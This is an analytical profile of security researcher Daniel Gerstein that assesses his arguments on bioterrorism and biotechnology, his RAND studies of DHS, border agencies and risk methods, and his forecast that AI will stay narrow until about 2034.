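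Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley are among the best-known critics of the democratization argument. Ouagrham-Gormley taught in the George Mason biodefense program that had trained Gerstein, according to Pandora Report's *Meet Your 2014 Summer Program Faculty*. She and Vogel wrote about CRISPR for the Bulletin the same year Gerstein did. In *Gene drives* (2016), they described the new fears as part of a series of similar warnings that began in the early 2000s, after scientists first synthesized a poliovirus.

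Their main objection is that scientists need more than tools and instructions. They also rely on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by working beside someone who already has it. Two cancer laboratories, for example, couldn't get the same results even after agreeing on equipment and methods. They found the reason only when their scientists worked side by side and saw that one team stirred its cells gently while the other shook them hard. While reading Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, the blogger behind Eukaryote Writes Blog recalled struggling to learn a basic laboratory technique from old papers, when any experienced biologist could have demonstrated it.

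CRISPR hasn't removed this difficulty. It often cuts DNA in the wrong places, and a fix that works in one kind of cell may fail in another. Many researchers order the materials, but far fewer publish results, and those near the leading American centers do better. This suggests that personal contact still matters.

Even a successful edit may not produce a better weapon. Soviet scientists engineered tularemia bacteria to resist many antibiotics, but the altered strains were less virulent than the originals. An attacker would also have to grow an agent and spread it effectively, as a 2017 article in The Conversation noted. These steps require different skills, so an attacker would probably need a team whose members would have to share what they knew while keeping the work secret.

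Gerstein came closest to answering such critics in *DIY Bio*, a June 2017 HSToday article that set out two views of amateur biologists. One is that powerful tools have reached people who don't understand the science and work under few controls, which makes accidents and misuse more likely. The other is that experimentation has always led to discovery and progress.

This doesn't really answer the point about skill. Gerstein treats a lack of understanding as a source of danger, while Vogel and Ouagrham-Gormley treat it as an obstacle to making weapons. Both can be right, because an untrained person with a gene-editing kit may be more likely to have an accident and still have almost no chance of making a weapon. The expertise needed to create a deadly virus is far beyond the typical amateur, according to Scientific American's *Should We Fear DIY Biologists' Use of Cutting-Edge Gene-Editing Technology?*.

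His better answer is the phrase "rogue microbiologist," since a microbiologist already has training. The FBI concluded that such a person, Bruce Ivins of an Army biodefense laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. But the case doesn't support the claim that biotechnology has become democratic. Ivins had long experience with anthrax and access to a government laboratory, and he needed neither gene editing nor cheap equipment. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the 1990s failed.

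More people can now carry out steps that once required a leading laboratory, which raises the risk of accidents and gives skilled insiders more options. The evidence doesn't show that one person could easily cause a catastrophe, so Gerstein's "literally" was too strong. His 2009 warning was more accurate because it also acknowledged how hard such an attack would be.

The barrier could still fall, because kits and automated laboratories can replace some manual skill, and an AI model that helps explain why an experiment failed could provide part of what a mentor used to. Vogel acknowledges that many experts worry about this, but describes the danger of AI-assisted biological weapons as distant. Past failures are weak evidence about attackers who will have better tools.

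The disagreement affects how governments should spend money. Gerstein complained in 2015 that officials had shifted their attention from deliberate attacks toward natural outbreaks such as Ebola. He argued that a weapon could expose people to far larger doses than nature does, so vaccines and drugs that normally work might fail. That is a good reason to study attacks separately. But natural outbreaks are certain to happen, and better disease detection and hospitals would help in either case, so the shift was more sensible than he acknowledged.

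### From biology to technology in general

In *The Story of Technology* (2019), Gerstein extended his worry about biology to technology as a whole. He defined technology as "the practical application of knowledge" and began its history with hand axes made almost two million years ago. ElFarmawi's *Book Review* (2022), in the Journal of Technology Education, identifies three trends in Gerstein's history: most technologies have both military and civilian uses, some transform whole industries or create new ones, and powerful tools become available to a growing share of the world's people.

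Gerstein thought the last of these trends had reached a new stage. In a talk about the book at George Mason University, he said that private individuals and groups outside government had never had access to so much power, though he also said that technology excited him. He was most concerned about biotechnology, AI and the "internet of things," the network of everyday devices that collect and exchange data. He thought the three were converging and that regulators were struggling to keep up. According to the publisher's description, the central question of *The Story of Technology* is whether people should develop something merely because research shows that they can, or first consider its likely effects on people's lives.

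According to ElFarmawi, Gerstein's main solution was to educate a generation of innovators who would foresee the risks of new products and avoid them. This would help with accidental harm by inventors but do little about the people he worried about most, those who would misuse technology on purpose.

Reviewers liked *The Story of Technology*, with some reservations. Publishers Weekly called it thought-provoking and generally accessible but complained about jargon. ElFarmawi thought Gerstein relied too heavily on his experience at DHS and wrote too little about business, health and other fields. The criticism has some merit, because security officials spend much of their time on what could go wrong.

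In *Tech Wars* (2022), Gerstein shifted his focus from individuals to nations. He explained in an American University podcast that he chose the word "war" over "competition" to convey how large and urgent he thought the problem was. He concluded that the United States wasn't prepared for such a war.

His diagnosis began with the research system that the United States built after the Second World War. Officials chose a mixture of projects that would solve current problems and projects that would explore ideas that might become useful much later. By Gerstein's figures, the government provided about 68 percent of the country's research and development funding in the late 1950s and early 1960s. By 2022 industry provided about 65 percent or more.

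He still saw an essential role for government in early research, which companies often avoid because it takes so long to pay off. His example was messenger RNA. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, supported work on it from about 2010, and a decade later messenger RNA became the basis of COVID-19 vaccines.

The government's share of research spending has fallen, but this can happen even while its spending rises, as long as industry's spending rises faster. The more important problem is that when companies pay for most research, officials have less control over which technologies appear and may learn about the dangers later.

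Gerstein used 5G mobile phone technology as an example of how a country could lose ground. He had already declared in 2019 that the United States had lost the 5G race. In the podcast he blamed early decisions about the radio spectrum, part of which the military and law enforcement wanted for themselves. He said the American approach required twice as many base stations, which would have made it about twice as expensive for countries building new networks. On this account, the United States had the technical ability to compete but made a poor choice about how to use it.

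He also blamed outdated institutions, saying that Americans use 21st-century technology with organizations from the 19th and 20th centuries and laws from the 18th. The internet's designers put sharing information ahead of security, and he expected the resulting weaknesses to get worse as billions more devices went online.

His remedies are new strategies, changes in organization and different uses of money, according to American University's *Daniel Gerstein, Tech Wars*. They follow from his diagnosis, and he had tried to make a research agency more strategic himself at DHS. In the preface to *Tech Wars*, he calls himself an operator and "perhaps even an accidental technologist," and says he doesn't look closely at how venture capitalists choose which technologies to back. The omission is important because these investors help decide which new companies survive, and if industry now leads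 American research, a plan to reform the system has to take account of them.

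## Research and public advice at RAND since 2014

Gerstein joined RAND as a senior policy researcher. People in that job lead or join teams that answer questions for a client, usually a government agency, by reading documents, interviewing officials and analyzing data. They also testify to Congress and write for the press. The CV Gerstein filed with the U.S. House of Representatives for a hearing on November 2, 2017, lists more than 40 articles and commentaries from his first three years at RAND, on subjects from Ebola to North Korea's nuclear program.

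Only part of his research is public. He was lead author of a secret 2017 study of Russia's non-strategic nuclear weapons, which are generally meant for the battlefield, and RAND restricted several of his other studies to official use.

He does some of his work through the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, which the federal government funds and RAND runs for DHS. Agencies use such centers to get long-term outside analysis, and often give them sensitive information they wouldn't share with an ordinary contractor.

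Gerstein studies DHS, a department he helped run. He knows how it works and which recommendations its officials could carry out. But he may also favor the offices and methods he knew there, and RAND now has an interest in keeping DHS as a customer.

### Advice to Congress on Homeland Security

On February 26, 2015, less than three months after leaving DHS, Gerstein told a House subcommittee how he would reform the department. He said Congress had hastily combined 22 agencies to create DHS, leaving a loose confederation under a small headquarters staff with too few resources. According to the House record of the hearing, he wanted a full review of what each part of DHS should do, followed by a law assigning those responsibilities.

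Gerstein insisted on a law because earlier reforms had faded without one. Secretary Jeh Johnson was trying to get the department's agencies to plan together through a campaign called Unity of Effort, and Gerstein feared it would lose momentum when the administration changed.

His model was the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which reorganized the Pentagon and reduced rivalry among the armed services. He acknowledged that DHS was a harder case. The Pentagon has a strict chain of command, but DHS depends on states, cities and companies that it can't command.

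Some of his proposals would have brought military practices to DHS. He wanted a budget plan covering several years, like the Pentagon's. He had seen unstable funding lead to 80 percent of a budget being spent in the last three months of one fiscal year. He also wanted two-year tours at headquarters for staff from elsewhere in homeland security. Headquarters officials would have to serve in one of the operating agencies before reaching the senior ranks, and agency officials would have to serve at headquarters.

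He also wanted to put research, development and purchasing in one organization. The Science and Technology Directorate developed equipment, but a different under secretary managed purchasing, so researchers could easily produce something that nobody had planned to buy. The proposal has some appeal, but it would also have created a more powerful version of the office he had just left. Separation also has advantages, because an organization that both develops and buys a product has less reason to look for its faults. The dispute over TSA's behavior detection program showed how much an agency needs a skeptical test of something it already wants to use.

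Gerstein complained that more than 120 committees, subcommittees and other bodies claimed some authority over DHS, which left it with conflicting guidance and too many reports to write. He was probably right, but the committee chairs who would have had to approve a simpler system would have lost power under it. In March 2017 he was still calling for a commission on the department's roles and missions.

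He testified again on June 24, 2015, at a hearing on two DHS programs for defending federal networks, EINSTEIN and Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM). The hearing came after hackers stole records from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency. The theft compromised the private data of more than 4 million people and may have exposed the records of 18 million.

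EINSTEIN places sensors at the edge of the network, where agencies connect to the internet, and compares traffic with signatures, the patterns left by known attacks. It may miss an attacker who uses a new method, so agencies also need a way to find intruders who have already got in. CDM puts sensors inside the network to look for unusual behavior, and a dashboard shows administrators which problems to fix first. Its first phase included keeping track of an agency's hardware and software. Gerstein told the subcommittee that OPM hadn't even mapped its own network.

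He called both programs necessary but insufficient, according to the U.S. House record. He wanted the government to move its most important data into "secure enclaves," separate parts of a network with tighter controls. Several national security agencies had already rebuilt their systems this way. He also asked for a national cybersecurity strategy and said the government had spent too much on sharing information and too little on protecting it.

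His best evidence was the timing of the OPM breach. The hackers got in during December 2014, and OPM found them in April only after upgrading its monitoring tools. Other agencies with old tools could have had intruders without knowing it. He was less convincing when he cited a military estimate of 250,000 "probes or attacks" an hour against government networks. A probe may be only an automated check for an open connection, so the estimate is weak evidence of how often anyone breaks in. He also gave no cost for the enclaves. Rebuilding old systems is expensive, and tighter controls make data harder for legitimate users to reach.

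He returned that September to discuss industry's recommendations for making DHS more efficient.

### Border agencies in Australia and Tunisia

Gerstein's most detailed public study of a government reorganization was of Australia's border agencies. In July 2015 the Australian government merged its customs service into its immigration department and created a uniformed Australian Border Force. A year later, the department hired RAND to assess the merger, and Gerstein led the project.

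His team read official documents going back to 2005 and interviewed senior leaders. They assessed whether the old organizations had needed reform by examining intelligence, investigations, detention, corruption, and staff training. They then checked performance data from 2014 to 2016 to see whether results had improved.

The case for reform was strong. Immigration had unlawfully detained people in two prominent cases that came to light in 2005, and still hadn't built adequate controls against similar failures. Customs had a corruption scandal at Sydney Airport in which police arrested eight officers and courts convicted three. Both organizations had tended to fix problems as they appeared without improving the skills of the whole workforce.

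RAND (2016) gave a mostly positive assessment of the merger. Performance had generally improved despite fewer resources and more work, and the researchers inferred "substantial efficiency gains." They called the one-year timetable unrealistic. Several senior officials thought full reform was at least three to five years away, and some thought it could take a generation. Building a common culture remained the hardest task.

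The evidence for the efficiency gains is limited. The department paid for the study and chose the five areas, and the people interviewed were mostly leaders with a stake in the merger's success. The department also hadn't set up mature measures of success before the merger began. More importantly, comparing results before and after a merger can't separate the merger's effects from those of other changes. RAND said that both organizations would have needed to transform even if they had stayed apart.

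RAND gave Gerstein an award for the impact of this work, and the department asked for a second evaluation. In *Looking to the Future of the Department of Immigration and Border Protection*, Gerstein, Edwards and colleagues (2018) found continued but uneven progress, with the most improvement in intelligence and the least in staff training. Investigators were doing better work, but a lack of money delayed their cases.

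The second evaluation also made the first one's praise for doing more with less look premature. It found that cuts had held back development in some areas and warned that taking savings early was "a self-defeating proposition." The warning was timely because Australia was about to fold the department into a still larger Department of Home Affairs. The evaluation also advised against setting timetables that staff could not meet and changing senior leaders frequently.

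In July 2017, Gerstein and six colleagues published *Managing Tunisia's Border*, with recommendations for tightening security while helping lawful travelers and goods cross. A restricted companion report assessed the country's existing border management.

Most of the same team then took up the problem more generally. In *Managing International Borders*, Gerstein, Atler and colleagues (2018) warned that American help can overwhelm the countries receiving it, because it comes from many departments and covers everything from policing to counterterrorism. They drew on experience in Jordan, Saudi Arabia, Niger and Morocco. Their warning resembles Gerstein's complaint that DHS had to answer to too many committees. In both cases, each participant may have a sensible purpose, but the receiving country or department has to reconcile them all.

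### How he compares risks

At Gerstein's hearing in February 2015, a GAO witness said DHS couldn't readily use its assessments of critical infrastructure to compare risks across the country. The department had carried out or required thousands of these assessments in three years, but they differed too much in length, detail and subject. In much of his later research, Gerstein has tried to solve this kind of problem.

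NASA also needed a way to compare different kinds of risk. A manager there might have to decide whether a possible engine fault deserves more attention than a contractor's likely delay, though engineers and accountants describe those risks in different terms. In RAND's *Developing a risk assessment methodology for the National Aeronautics and Space Administration* (2016), Gerstein and seven coauthors gave NASA's strategy office a common framework for comparing risks to the agency's programs, fitted to the way NASA manages, operates and buys things.

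Gerstein also co-wrote *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* with Willis, Tighe and seven others for DHS's policy office. It sets out a consistent method for describing threats and natural hazards that others were meant to be able to repeat and check.

RAND's *Emerging Technology and Risk Analysis* series applies this approach to technologies that are still developing. Gerstein and Erin Leidy wrote the 2024 volume on AI and critical infrastructure, which shows how the approach works. NISO, an information standards organization that counts RAND among its members, summarizes the method in *Artificial Intelligence and Critical Infrastructure (Rand Analysis)*.

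The first step is to decide which uses of the technology to study. For AI there were two. The operator of a power grid or water system could use AI to monitor and control it, and an enemy could use AI to attack it.

They then ask how available the technology will be over the next ten years, and consider five things that affect the answer:

- how mature the science and technology are
- whether there are practical uses and a market
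- what resources are available
- which legal, ethical, policy or regulatory obstacles stand in the way
- how easily people can obtain the technology

AI's maturity was hard to judge because AI depends on progress in other areas, including advanced chips, powerful computers, robotics and the ability to collect and protect data. A chip shortage, for example, could slow many uses of AI at once.

Finally, the authors build scenarios and examine the threat, vulnerability and consequence in each. If a utility uses AI to balance supply and demand on its grid, the threat is an attacker who wants to interfere and is able to, the vulnerability is a weakness that would let the attacker in, and the consequence is the harm from a blackout. Separating the three helps a manager choose a remedy. Better security reduces the vulnerability, while backup generators at hospitals reduce the consequence of a successful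 attack.

Gerstein and Leidy concluded that AI would probably spread through most of society, including critical infrastructure. They expected it to have many of the same problems as earlier information technology, such as weak cybersecurity and difficulty protecting data. According to RAND, they relied on research about "smart cities," which use sensors and networks to run public services. That research was a sensible source for a 22-page study, but it probably covers traffic and utilities in modern cities better than old equipment elsewhere.

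The method is useful mainly because it requires experts to state their assumptions, so others can see where they disagree. It can't make a guess about 2034 accurate. It also has to allow for attackers who adapt. If a utility strengthens one system, an attacker may switch to another. The threat therefore depends partly on the vulnerabilities, as Gerstein had recognized in his book on bioterrorism.

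GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that DHS's guidance to agencies on the risks of AI to infrastructure didn't lead them to fully measure how much harm an attack could cause or how likely one was. Gerstein's framework at least includes both factors.

The series also covers synthetic pandemics, which are outbreaks caused by engineered viruses. In *Emerging Technology and Risk Analysis*, Gerstein, Espinosa and Leidy (2024) judged that more potential terrorists would gain access to the relevant knowledge and capabilities over ten years. They thought the spread of biotechnology had already increased the number of people who could do dangerous research. The Sociable quotes the passages containing these judgments in *The more RAND describes the motives behind a synthetic pandemic*, a commentary that also hints about the origins of COVID-19. The quoted passages do not support those hints.

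This claim is more careful than Gerstein's 2015 warning about a single "rogue microbiologist," but it still doesn't settle his critics' objection about practical skill.

### Will AI still be narrow in 2034?

Gerstein and Leidy sorted AI into three categories. Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) handles particular tasks, artificial general intelligence (AGI) has roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, and artificial superintelligence exceeds those abilities. They judged that AI would "very likely still only have achieved ANI" by the end of their ten-year period, around 2034.

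That forecast looks much too confident in late 2026. METR, an independent evaluator, measures how long tasks take a skilled person and finds the longest ones an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. The length was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. Most of the tasks involve software, so the results don't establish that AI has every human ability, but they show very fast progress on long and difficult work.

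Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a provisional 65 percent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Legg uses the term for an AI that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can. If Legg's odds are right, Gerstein and Leidy's forecast will probably be proved wrong more than six years before the period it covers ends.

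The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), he gave 2040 as a median estimate for full automation. This supports Gerstein and Leidy less than it seems to, because full automation is a higher bar than AGI. A system could think as well as a person long before businesses had replaced all human work. Erdil also gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The chance would be higher with the five years after that included, so even this relatively cautious view hardly supports "very likely."

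Part of the problem is that the categories don't fit today's leading models. A single model can now write software, prove theorems and discuss almost any subject, so it is hardly narrow in the ordinary sense, but it may still lack some abilities that most people have. Such models fall between narrow AI and AGI, and they matter a great deal to anyone protecting a power grid, because an attacker doesn't need AGI if a model can do a day's skilled work.

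The mistake doesn't invalidate the rest of the analysis, because infrastructure operators have to secure their data and software whatever their AI is called. But a ten-year assessment should examine AGI even if it seems unlikely, because risk depends on consequences as well as probability, and the consequences could be enormous.

### Workshop, board and business roles

Gerstein also contributed to *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He is one of its 15 listed authors but was not one of the four organizers. Microsoft, which sells AI products, paid for the workshop and the report.

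According to CSET, the participants thought AI could improve infrastructure and help operators detect cyberattacks, but would also create new means of attack. This is consistent with what Gerstein and Leidy had written earlier that year. There were so many authors that it is impossible to tell which ideas were Gerstein's.

His CV shows that by 2017 he had also served on a study advisory group for the global security directorate at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and helped review research projects for the Center for the Advancement of Science in Space.

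In August 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *Daniel M. Gerstein* page listed him as board secretary, a RAND senior policy researcher and an adjunct professor at American University. Board members don't usually write an organization's research, so the federation's publications on AI aren't evidence of his views unless they name him.

Ridge-Lane listed him in May 2026 as "Venture Partner, Technology." Venture partners typically help a firm find and assess promising companies, often part-time. The role could conflict with his research if he evaluated a technology for DHS that the firm had invested in. No public evidence suggests he has done this, but the potential conflict is a good reason for him to disclose the position when he advises the government on what to buy.
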